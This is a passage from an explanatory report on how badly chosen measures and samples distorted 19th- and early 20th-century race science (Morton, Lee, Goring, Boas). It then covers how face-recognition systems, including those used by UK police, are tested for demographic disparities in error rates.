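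Gould tried to avoid this by averaging each subgroup first and then averaging the results, so that a large batch of Peruvian skulls would count no more than a small batch of Iroquois ones. His method suits a question about peoples and averaging all the skulls suits a question about individuals, but Morton never made clear which he was asking. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that Morton's collection can't be used to answer either question, so neither man's averages were right.

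They also calculated that the variance in volume among individual skulls in Morton's collection was 44 times the variance among his races, so knowing the race he had assigned to a skull would be almost no help in guessing its volume. The differences between races were so small that minor decisions about which skulls to include could easily change the ranking. Tiedemann had looked at the overlap between groups and Morton at the averages, and Mitchell points out that neither man justified his choice.

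Researchers could also choose a bad comparison group. Several anatomists had weighed the brains of famous men and found them heavier than average. Lee questioned that average, which came largely from bodies in hospital dissecting rooms, many of them "emaciated and worn out". The same comparison would probably have linked genius to a heavier body too.

### Does a larger skull mean a better mind?

The accuracy of Morton's shot measurements has helped keep his ranking in circulation, but it doesn't show that skull size indicates intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues quote a 2003 paper that says Morton's results "have stood the test of time". The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who co-wrote it, believed that differences in brain size explained racial differences in intelligence. Members of a white supremacist website also celebrated the 2011 re-measurement.

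*Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures the quality its user claims to measure, which is separate from whether the measurement is accurate. A bathroom scale may give a man's weight correctly to the nearest gram, but his weight doesn't show whether he is kind. Repeating the measurement or buying a better scale would not change that.

To test construct validity, a researcher needs evidence of the quality that does not depend on the measurement. For skull volume, that means judging people's intelligence without looking at their heads, then checking whether the more intelligent people have larger skulls. The researcher also has to check whether something else explains the differences in volume, such as body size or sex, which Morton did not take into account. Lewis and colleagues, who defend his measurements, say that differences in skull capacity between populations are largely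 due to climate. Native Americans lived at every latitude, and the average capacities of their groups span the full range. Lewis and colleagues also doubt that Morton equated capacity with intelligence. If he didn't, his table gives no support to the ranking at the front of his book.

Lee carried out the missing test. She worked at University College London with the statistician and eugenicist Karl Pearson, who edited her paper. Nobody can pour shot into the head of a living person, so she used several series of skulls to work out formulas for estimating capacity from the outside of the head. The main one for men was

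capacity = 0.000337 × (length − 11) × (breadth − 11) × (height − 11) + 406

with the head in millimetres and the capacity in cubic centimetres. The 11 allows for the tissue covering the skull. Pearson's own head was 191 millimetres long, 150 broad and 135 high, which gives 1,452 cubic centimetres. That put him eighteenth of the 25 members of the college's staff on her list.

Lee's best-known list ranks 35 anatomists who attended a meeting in Dublin in June 1898. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Statistician Who Debunked Sexist Myths About Skull Size and Intelligence* says Lee walked into the meeting and measured them herself, but her paper credits the measurements to a laboratory at Trinity College and says a journal had already published them. The first 18 men on the list averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres in skull capacity, and the other 17 averaged 1,468. Lee thought it would take "a bold man"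 to claim that the first group was cleverer. Julius Kollmann, whom she considered one of the ablest anthropologists alive, ranked last at 1,372.

Sir William Turner, an eminent Edinburgh anatomist, came twenty-eighth. He was also an examiner of the thesis on which the paper was based, and he attacked its quality and originality. Galton eventually had to settle the dispute, and Lee got her doctorate.

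She also studied 30 women at Bedford College in London. She knew their work well and sorted them into ten clever, ten medium and ten dull students. She then sorted them again by skull capacity and found no correspondence between the two lists. The largest estimated capacity among the students was 1,647 cubic centimetres, more than those of 32 of the 35 anatomists.

Lee concluded that there was "no marked correlation" between skull capacity and intellectual power within either sex. A defender of craniometry could reply that what mattered was the brain, and that skull capacity was only a stand-in for it. Lee had no measurements that linked the two directly, but she thought that brain weight must follow skull capacity closely, so her results gave no encouragement to the belief that heavier brains were better ones. She admitted that this step was not certain, because two things can each be correlated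 with a third without being correlated with each other. A child tends to resemble both parents, but the parents need not resemble each other. In the same way, brain weight could be linked to both capacity and ability even if those two had nothing to do with each other. If the correlation between brain weight and capacity is *a*, and the correlation between capacity and ability is *b*, then the correlation between brain weight and ability can lie anywhere in the range

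*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is zero, the range runs from −0.6 to 0.6. Lee's figures therefore counted against a link between ability and skull capacity, which Morton had measured, but they could not rule out a link between ability and brain weight.

Her groups were also small, and nearly all the men had already succeeded in academic life, so she could have missed a relationship that appears only across the whole range of ability. She had only reputations and her own opinion to judge their ability. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) compared head height with teachers' judgements of intelligence in a much larger sample of 2,005 schoolboys, and again found no marked correlation. The American biologist Raymond Pearl used Pearson's methods on other data and found a very slight positive correlation, but he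 warned against generalising from it. Lee's results therefore don't prove that the correlation is zero, but they do show that it was far too weak for craniometrists' purposes.

Lee did not reject racial hierarchy. She called the Ainu of Japan "primitive" and "uncivilised" in her paper, and she agreed with Pearson that the brain's folds and connections were more likely than its size to distinguish one race from another. According to MacTutor's *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers*, she did not oppose Pearson's racial views and seems to have accepted his eugenics.

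### Goring's convicts

Charles Goring, a prison doctor who also worked with Pearson, tested Lombroso's theory of the born criminal. According to *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* (Driver, 1957), Goring and other prison doctors spent twelve years recording 96 traits for each of more than 3,000 English convicts, and Pearson's laboratory helped to analyse the data. Goring published the results in *The English Convict* (1913).

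Goring complained that Lombroso had relied too much on his eyes. To show why that was risky, he compared a composite of 30 imaginative portraits of criminals with a composite of 30 photographic ones, and the two looked very different. He also objected that Lombroso treated anything far from the average as a sign of disease, even though some people in any population will have unusually large jaws.

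One way Goring looked for a physical criminal type was to compare convicts with one another. He reasoned that if criminality showed in the body, burglars should differ physically from fraudsters, and frequent offenders from occasional ones. For 37 physical traits, the average correlation with type of crime was 0.107, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. Chance alone would have given about 0.075. He checked only a few traits, such as height and head shape, against how often or how long a man had been in prison, and found no relationship.

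He also compared some convicts' traits with those of other people, including Oxford and Cambridge students, London professors, Scottish psychiatric patients, German army recruits and British Royal Engineers. The only significant difference he found was that the convicts' heads were slightly smaller in circumference than the Engineers' and tended to shrink with age. A 1913 newspaper report, *English Convict*, quotes him as writing that "no evidence has emerged" of a physical criminal type such as Lombroso's.

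Critics had good reasons to question Goring's study. He could compare only a handful of traits with those of people outside prison, and different people had measured the comparison groups, using different techniques. Students and professors also came from classes that sent few people to prison. This may not matter much, because class differences should have made convicts and students look less alike, and Goring still found almost no difference. The objection to his statistical corrections was stronger. He adjusted the figures for age, height and intelligence, which critics argued could remove real differences along with misleading ones.

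One obvious difference was that convicts, except for fraudsters, were shorter and lighter than the general population. Goring explained this partly by class, since most convicts came from poorer classes, whose members were smaller on average. He also thought a weak man had less chance of escaping arrest. He pointed out that convicts in Scotland and New South Wales differed markedly in build from those in England, which made no sense if small men were naturally criminal.

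He was much less careful about intelligence. He reported a correlation of about 0.66 between criminality and "defective intelligence", but the convicts had not taken an intelligence test, although one was available. Instead, the investigators had sorted them by impression into categories from intelligent to imbecile. This is a problem of construct validity, since an impression of a prisoner may reflect his schooling or manners as much as his intelligence.

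Goring then treated this deficiency as mostly inborn. He believed that everyone had some degree of "criminal diathesis", a constitutional tendency towards crime that could not be measured directly. His main evidence included a correlation of 0.60 between parents and children in criminality. But children usually share their parents' neighbourhood and poverty as well as their genes. Goring tried to rule out the influence of bad company by showing that children resembled their parents about as much in sexual offences and damage to property as in theft and fraud, crimes he thought needed more teaching. That is some evidence against the idea that parents train their children in particular crimes, but it doesn't rule out the effects of everything else that families share.

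Goring's main remedy for crime was eugenic. He wanted the state to regulate the reproduction of traits he linked to crime, such as "feeble-mindedness", epilepsy and insanity. Criminologists remember him for disproving Lombroso, but he did not reject the idea that some people are born with a strong tendency towards crime, only the idea that anybody could see it in their faces.

### Boas and the children of immigrants

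To separate the effects of heredity and environment, a researcher needs people of similar descent who grew up in different places. The anthropologist Franz Boas found them in New York, where he and his assistants measured nearly 18,000 European immigrants and their children for the US Immigration Commission. Some of the children were born in Europe and others in the United States, so he could compare the two within each immigrant group.

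Boas published his first results in 1910 and the full study in 1912. Jewish children from eastern European families had somewhat longer heads if they were born in the United States than if they were born abroad, while Sicilian children born in the United States had somewhat rounder ones. The cephalic index of both groups changed by no more than a few points, but anthropologists had treated it as a fixed mark of race, and Ripley's three European races depended partly on it. Gravlee, Leonard and Bernard (2019), in *Franz Boas's Immigrant Study*, write that the most striking result at the time was that the index could change within a generation. Congress still adopted its immigration quotas in 1924.

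In 1928 Boas answered his critics by publishing all his raw data. About 75 years later, two teams re-analysed the data and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz reported in 2002 that being born in America affected head shape very little compared with ancestry. Long-headed parents had long-headed children in both Europe and America, and the differences between ethnic groups were much larger than any change after immigration. They concluded that Boas's study could no longer be used as evidence that the environment shapes the skull. A year later, Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard concluded in *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* that Boas had largely been right.

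The teams were asking different questions. Suppose three immigrants have cephalic indices of 78, 81 and 84, and their American-born children have indices of 79, 82 and 85. The children differ from one another by the same amounts as their parents do, so a team that asks how well parents predict their children will find that inheritance explains all the differences among the children. But each child's index is also one point higher than the parent's, which a team looking for an effect of the new environment will count as evidence of one.

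Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. It can be high even while the environment is shifting everyone's measurements, so a highly heritable trait is not necessarily fixed. *Evolving a Field*, a 2026 paper on the study of human evolution, criticises race scientists for treating heritability as if it ruled out such changes.

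Gravlee and colleagues argued in *Boas's changes in bodily form* (2003), a reply to Sparks and Jantz, that the two teams' results were largely consistent. Both teams found that ancestry had a strong influence and birthplace had at most a small one. The teams disagreed about whether so small a change counted as evidence of plasticity, and about what Boas had claimed. Gravlee and colleagues accused Sparks and Jantz of attributing to Boas a position he had explicitly rejected.

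Sparks and Jantz's results count against one of Boas's suggestions, that different groups might be converging on a common American type. His best evidence came from the Jewish and Sicilian children, whose heads had changed most, while other groups changed little. Boas also never established what caused the changes. A later genetic study, *Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans*, says he probably underestimated the influence of genes, but it also mentions research that found a small effect of soft diets on skull shape.

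Even a small environmental effect counts against a racial theory that depends on head shape never changing. It does not refute the weaker claim that head shape runs in families, which both teams accept. But neither re-analysis gives any reason to think a long head is better than a round one.

### What better measurement could have fixed

A modern scanner that could measure the inside of a skull almost perfectly would have removed the errors in Morton's seed measurements, but lead shot had already removed most of them by 1849. He would still have had the same skulls, taken from robbed graves. Fixing the sample would have required a different collection and a decision, before any measuring, about which populations it should represent.

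A scanner would not have helped him learn whether large skulls went with intelligence either, nor would Broca's detailed instructions for packing shot into a skull. To find out, he would have needed to assess the abilities of living people, as Lee tried to do. If he had found a real gap in ability between two groups, he would have needed a study more like Boas's to learn whether it was inborn or came from upbringing.

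## How is a face system tested for demographic bias?

Alice Lee had to judge who was clever mostly from reputations and her own opinion. People who test face-matching software have better evidence, because passport and arrest records normally show whether two photographs are of the same person. Testers can count the software's mistakes and check whether it makes more of them for some groups. A *demographic disparity* is a difference in error rates or outcomes between groups such as races, sexes or ages.

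### How the test works

A test for demographic disparity has four steps.

1. Collect photographs with labels for who is in each one and for that person's sex, age and origin.
2. Choose one match threshold and apply it to everyone.
3. Calculate the error rates for each group and for combinations of groups, such as women over 65 from West Africa.
4. Compare the rates.

The labels usually come from government records. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results for face-matching software, sorts people into 50 groups by two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. NIST's immigration photographs have no record of ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth as a rough substitute and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents.

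Researchers often make the mistake of setting a separate threshold for each group, which can hide differences in false match rates. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.70 has a false match rate of 0.1% for one group and 1% for another. A researcher could raise the second group's threshold to 0.80, bring its rate down to 0.1%, and report that the system treats both groups alike. But at an airport gate that uses 0.70 for everybody, the false match rate will still be ten times as high for the second group. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), most academic studies hid differences in this way. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) says that most papers still give each group its own threshold.

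To measure false matches, testers compare pairs of photographs of different people, which they call impostor pairs. The two people should be similar in sex, age and origin, because random pairs are too easy to tell apart. Someone who travels on a stolen passport will probably choose one whose owner looks like them. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people by age, sex and race gave a false positive rate about 100 times higher than random pairing did.

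Random pairs can also hide a disparity. In a mostly European set of photographs, a random draw would usually pair a Nigerian woman with a European. The software would rarely confuse them, and the tester would learn little about how often it confuses two Nigerian women.

Small groups limit what a test can detect. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in every 100,000 impostor pairs produce a false match overall. At that rate, 100,000 pairs from one group would produce three false matches on average, but chance alone could easily make it one or six. A tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can only say, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Splitting people into narrower groups makes each *n* smaller. NIST compares more than a billion impostor pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report *Face Recognition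 Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, but estimates for the smallest groups are still noisy. The same photograph also appears in many pairs, so a billion pairs contain less information than a billion independent trials would.

### *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face software, tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. It did not test face matching. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China.

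Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two sets of faces that other researchers used for testing. About 80% of one set and 86% of the other had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one set. A product could fail on most of those women and still score well overall on that set.

They therefore made a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their countries' populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

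| Product (2017) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Each figure is the share of the group that the product misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru label it as one minus the positive predictive value, but the numbers in their table are consistent only if it is the misclassified share. A coin toss would misclassify 50%, so two of the products did only moderately better than chance on darker-skinned women.

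Grouping the results by both sex and skin type revealed more than grouping them by either one alone. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women overall, but 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. It did slightly better with darker-skinned men than with lighter-skinned men, so darker skin alone cannot explain its errors.

One objection is that the European portraits were sharper and more uniform than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who had good portraits and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so zero errors in that group is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. The comparison with darker men is much more reliable because there were about 190 of them.

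As a possible cause, Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions.

| Product | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
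|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These error rates suggest that public criticism pushed the three named companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved too. The companies did not have the researchers' portraits, so they are less likely to have trained their products just to pass the test.

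These error rates do not apply to face matching. Grother and colleagues complained that people often treated them as if they did, and set out to measure face matching directly.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken more hastily at border crossings.

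They found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by a factor of less than 3.

With the application portraits, most algorithms had their highest false positive rates for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and their lowest for Eastern Europeans. With the US mugshots, Native Americans had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

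Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern. They had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted search algorithms with no detectable disparity in false positives. The size and even the direction of a disparity depend on the algorithm, so a general claim that "facial recognition is biased against" some group may be wrong for the system an auditor is examining.

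False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any group, despite a raised false positive rate. Both could happen if an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to all pairs of Black faces, because more pairs showing different people would then score above the threshold and fewer pairs showing the same person would score below it. But Grother and colleagues warned that the low false negative rate might have another explanation, such as less time between a person's two photographs. In the border pictures, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false negatives than others.

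Anyone claiming bias needs to specify which error they mean. When investigators search a database without a threshold, the disparity in false positives doesn't matter, because a search for anyone outside the database returns only wrong people, whatever that person's group. The outcome then depends on the human reviewer, whom Grother and colleagues did not test.

They also did not test stills from surveillance cameras or try to explain the disparities.

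### What newer tests have found

NIST's demographic tables, last updated in March 2025, still show large disparities in false matches. The Federation of American Scientists compared false match rates across groups for the most accurate system in those tables. About 1 in 15,000 impostor pairs produced a false match for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, compared with about 1 in 50 for women over 65 from West Africa, a ratio of 358 before rounding.

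That ratio compares the worst of many groups with one of the best, so random noise tends to exaggerate it. Averages over larger groups are more reliable. Among the ten most accurate systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

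Wrong labels could account for some of this. If a visa office files a photograph under the wrong name, the software may correctly match it to another photograph of the same person, and the test will count a false match. Such mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation that in practice his company finds differences of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. He did not publish the evidence, and his company sells the software, so NIST's figures deserve more weight.

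Greater accuracy does not reliably make a system perform more equally across demographic groups. The Federation followed eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their disparities by origin, sex and age over time, while SenseTime's grew.

NIST published an updated guide for database searches in December 2025. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match about 200 times as often as equivalent searches for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

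Part of the 200-fold difference came from the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. The chance that a search produces a false match is roughly the false match rate times the number of people in the database. If false matches occur almost entirely within groups, only people from the same group count toward that number. Dividing each group's chance of a false match by its number of people in the database reduces the difference to about 60-fold, which is the algorithm's contribution.

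A group can also be a minority in the database and still get most of the errors. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where *f* is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. About 20% of searches for women who aren't in the database return a false match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men.

#### Multimodal language models

Some researchers now use general-purpose AI models to compare faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models that accept both images and text. They showed each model pairs of faces and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that both faces belonged to the same person. They left out one model because it only ever gave two different answers.

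The other eight models were all far less accurate than dedicated face-matching software. On one set of photographs, white people had the highest error rate with five of the eight models, while on another, Black people had the highest with all eight. The familiar ranking of groups therefore does not necessarily hold for a new kind of system or a different set of photographs.

Öztürk and colleagues ranked the groups by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. They found that threshold separately for each group, so the rankings show which groups' faces a model was worst at telling apart, but not which groups would have the highest error rates under a shared threshold. The models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models may perform differently.

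#### Evidence in court

A forensic examiner may report a likelihood ratio instead of a match:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this score if the photos show the same person) / (probability of this score if they show different people)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the two photos show the same person than if they show different people. The examiner converts scores into ratios using a calibration built from many pairs of photos whose identities are known. If photos of different people from one group tend to get high scores when compared, a high score is weaker evidence that two photos from that group show the same person, but a calibration based on a mixed population doesn't account for this.

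Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, measured the effect by testing a commercial system used by forensic examiners and seven open-source systems on 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. On simulated security-camera pictures and video, using one calibration for all groups overstated the strength of the evidence for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European faces. The difference between the most overstated and most understated groups was a factor of about five. If the calibration is right for the average group, a reported likelihood ratio of 1,000 should be about 470 for an Indonesian face and about 2,600 for a Northern European one.

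Computer-generated faces may be biased themselves, and the effect shrank by about half when Geradts used a different image generator. He therefore repeated the test on two sets of real faces. White people's ratios were again too low and Indian people's too high. The effect was similar in size in one set and much smaller in the other.

Geradts found almost no difference between groups on computer-generated passport photos. This is weak reassurance, because NIST finds large disparities with good-quality real portraits. In one of Geradts's own sets of real photos, the false match rate in the group with the highest rate was 6 to 19 times that in the group with the lowest.

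### Ratios, gaps and the Gini coefficient

Testers need a way to summarise results for 50 groups and hundreds of algorithms. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, covers how to measure differences in biometric systems' performance between demographic groups. It recommends applying the same threshold to every group and reporting the differences in both kinds of error.

Suppose a system has false match rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9% for three groups. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The absolute gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 percentage points.

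The ratio and the gap both ignore the middle group. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, includes every group. For *D* groups, Linghu and colleagues give the standard's version as

Gini = *D*/(*D* − 1) × (sum of the differences between all pairs of groups, counted in both directions) / (2 × *D*² × mean rate)

It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. In the example, the three differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. They add up to 1.6, or 3.2 when counted in both directions. The mean rate is 0.4, so

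Gini = 3/2 × 3.2 / (2 × 9 × 0.4) = 0.67

Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor *D*/(*D* − 1), and without it the same system would score 0.44. The factor matters most when there are few groups, so an auditor should check which formula a supplier used before comparing two scores.

Now suppose that a new version of the software divides all three false match rates by ten.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
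|---|---|---|
| False match rates | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.9% | 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.09% |
| Highest-to-lowest ratio | 9 | 9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Absolute gap | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs in the worst-off group | 900 | 90 |

The ratio and the Gini coefficient show no improvement in the new version. But if people use it as often as the old one, the worst-off group will have 810 fewer false matches in every 100,000 impostor pairs. That group's false match rate is still nine times the best-off group's, so an auditor needs both the relative measures and the absolute gap to see what has improved and what disparity remains.

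Relative measures can also make a useless system look fair. Of the models Öztürk and colleagues tested, Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient for ethnicity on the harder set of photographs, at 0.02, because its error rates were almost equally high for every ethnic group. Its equal error rate was 49%, which is about as good as guessing.

Ratios become unstable when rates are very low. If the best-off group has no false matches in a test, the ratio is infinite, even if the worst-off group has only one. NIST also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, which gives 3.4 in the example. This is steadier than dividing by the lowest rate, but it still fails if any group's rate is zero.

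The Federation of American Scientists argues that absolute differences in error rates matter most in practice, and that a ratio hardly matters if the rates are one and two in a billion. But it advises against ignoring ratios from tests with good photographs, because the same ratio may persist or grow when the photographs are poor and errors are common. A more accurate system may also attract more users and so produce more errors in total.

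### Why error rates differ

False negatives and false positives have partly different causes. NIST attributes most false negatives to problems with the photographs or changes in a person's appearance. False positives occur even with excellent portraits, so better cameras will not eliminate them.

**Image exposure.** A camera set for lighter skin can underexpose a dark face, and one set for darker skin can overexpose a pale one. Both errors lose detail, so two photos of the same person may no longer look alike. A camera at a fixed height causes a similar problem by photographing very tall or short people at an angle. But poor exposure doesn't seem to explain false matches. When Geradts adjusted for image quality, sex, age and features such as glasses and facial hair, the effect of ancestry on strangers' similarity scores fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

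**Hairstyle.** Long hair can cover part of the face, which may contribute to higher error rates for women. An unusual beard can make a man easier to recognise until he shaves it off. Because hairstyles vary with sex, country and fashion, their effect can be mistaken for an effect of sex or race.

**Training data.** A network learns to tell apart the people in its training data. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a training set with only one Black person. The network would probably learn to identify that person by dark skin, and would then confuse other Black people with one another. The Chinese algorithms that do well with East Asian faces are good evidence that training data matters, since their developers probably trained them on many more such faces.

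Training a network on equal numbers of photographs from each group reduces disparities but does not eliminate them. Linghu and colleagues still found disparities after training networks on more than 1.3 million photographs divided evenly among four ethnic groups. One reason may be that the photographs were not comparable across groups, since the Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture. Linghu and colleagues think balancing mainly improves a group's average scores, while false matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike. They reduced the disparities further by giving the network extra training on separating similar people from the same group.

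NIST says that false positives arise mainly from anatomical similarity between faces. Similarity among people in the same group is probably not the full explanation, because some algorithms, including Chinese ones, distinguish between East Asian strangers much better than others do when comparing the same faces. Similarity in an embedding also depends on which facial features the network has learned to use.

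Geradts ran into the same difficulty when he made his computer-generated people. With one image generator, he had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, but only 26% of the Northern European ones. The generator may have drawn West Africans with too little variety, or the face recogniser he used to find duplicates may have been worse at telling West Africans apart.

For commercial systems, outsiders usually cannot work out how much each cause contributes, because the companies rarely disclose what they trained on.

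## What have tests and inspections of police facial recognition found?

Outsiders can count the mistakes a commercial system makes with different groups, even if they may not be able to explain why it makes more with some. The British government has paid for such counts for several systems that its police use. British police match faces in three ways. In retrospective facial recognition, they search custody photographs after a crime for the person in a still image. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. An officer can also photograph somebody with a phone and run a search on the spot.

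In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the database who looks like the suspect and may live at the other end of the country. When police scan faces on the street, it usually harms the person in front of the camera.

### Testing the Police National Database

The Police National Database includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, using software from the company Cognitec.

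The National Physical Laboratory described its test of that software in a report dated October 2025. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The reference database had about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White women and men. To count false positives, the testers ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had left out of the database.

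| Person searched for | Wrong face returned at 0.85 | At 0.8 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the software falsely matched Black women almost 100 times as often as White women. Newspapers repeated this ratio, but it is unreliable because the rate for White women is based on about one false match in roughly 800 searches. At 0.7, the ratio falls to about 5, but the gap between the two groups' false match rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

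At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, and the disparity was instead in how often the software found people who were in the database. It found 99% of Asian men, 90.5% of White men and 83% of Black men.

These photographs were much better than most that police work with. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas an investigator may have a frame from a doorbell camera. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which makes false matches more likely at any given threshold. The test is therefore better evidence of which groups get more false matches than of how many false matches police see.

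### What "equitable" means

The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if its performance does not differ between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference is inconsequential for the people affected.

The condition about statistical significance is the weak one. The laboratory calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference can fall short of significance because it is tiny or because there were too few volunteers to be sure of it, so a system is more likely to pass a smaller test. The laboratory explains that differences would have been harder to detect with fewer than 401 people, but it still treats a failure to find a significant difference as a pass.

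Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. At a threshold of 0.85, about seven of the nearly 600 searches for them (1.2%) returned a stranger, while none of the searches for White people did. The laboratory judged the variation at that threshold too small to be statistically significant. That is a fair statistical judgement, because photographs of the same woman resemble one another, so if one matches a stranger, several others probably will too. The seven false matches might come from just one or two women, so the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 600.

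The same fact means the test could easily miss a real problem. Suppose 2% of Black women look enough like somebody in the database to be matched with that person repeatedly. A random sample of 60 Black women would include none of them about 30% of the time (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30). In that case, the testers would see no false matches and call the system equitable.

### Who ends up on the list

When a retrospective search returns the wrong person, the error can harm that person rather than the one in the still image. The laboratory therefore also counted the people the software wrongly ranked first. Most of them belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for, so how often each group is wrongly ranked first depends partly on whom police search for.

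The National Physical Laboratory first assumed equal numbers of searches for all six groups, then reweighted the results to match arrests in England and Wales. The table uses a threshold of 0.7.

| Group | Share of searches, equal mix | Share of people wrongly listed | Share of searches, arrest mix | Share of people wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 17% | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 17% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
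| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 17% | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 17% | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. The table supports this in one sense, since with the arrest mix, White men go from the smallest group among the wrongly listed to the largest, and Black women's share falls from 37% to 9%.

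But the mix of people arrested doesn't cancel out the algorithm's disparity. Black women are 1% of the people searched for and 9% of those wrongly listed, while White men are 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those wrongly listed. The number of wrong listings depends on the number of searches multiplied by the error rate per search, so a group is worse off when police search for it often and the software handles it badly. Asian men are the clearest case, at 7% of searches and 27% of those wrongly listed.

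Both mixes are hypothetical, and the test database had equal numbers of each group. The real database has its own imbalances, which would change the shares again.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs knew about the disparity more than a year before the public did. Drawing on internal documents, the journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 from the laboratory's review, which found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity.

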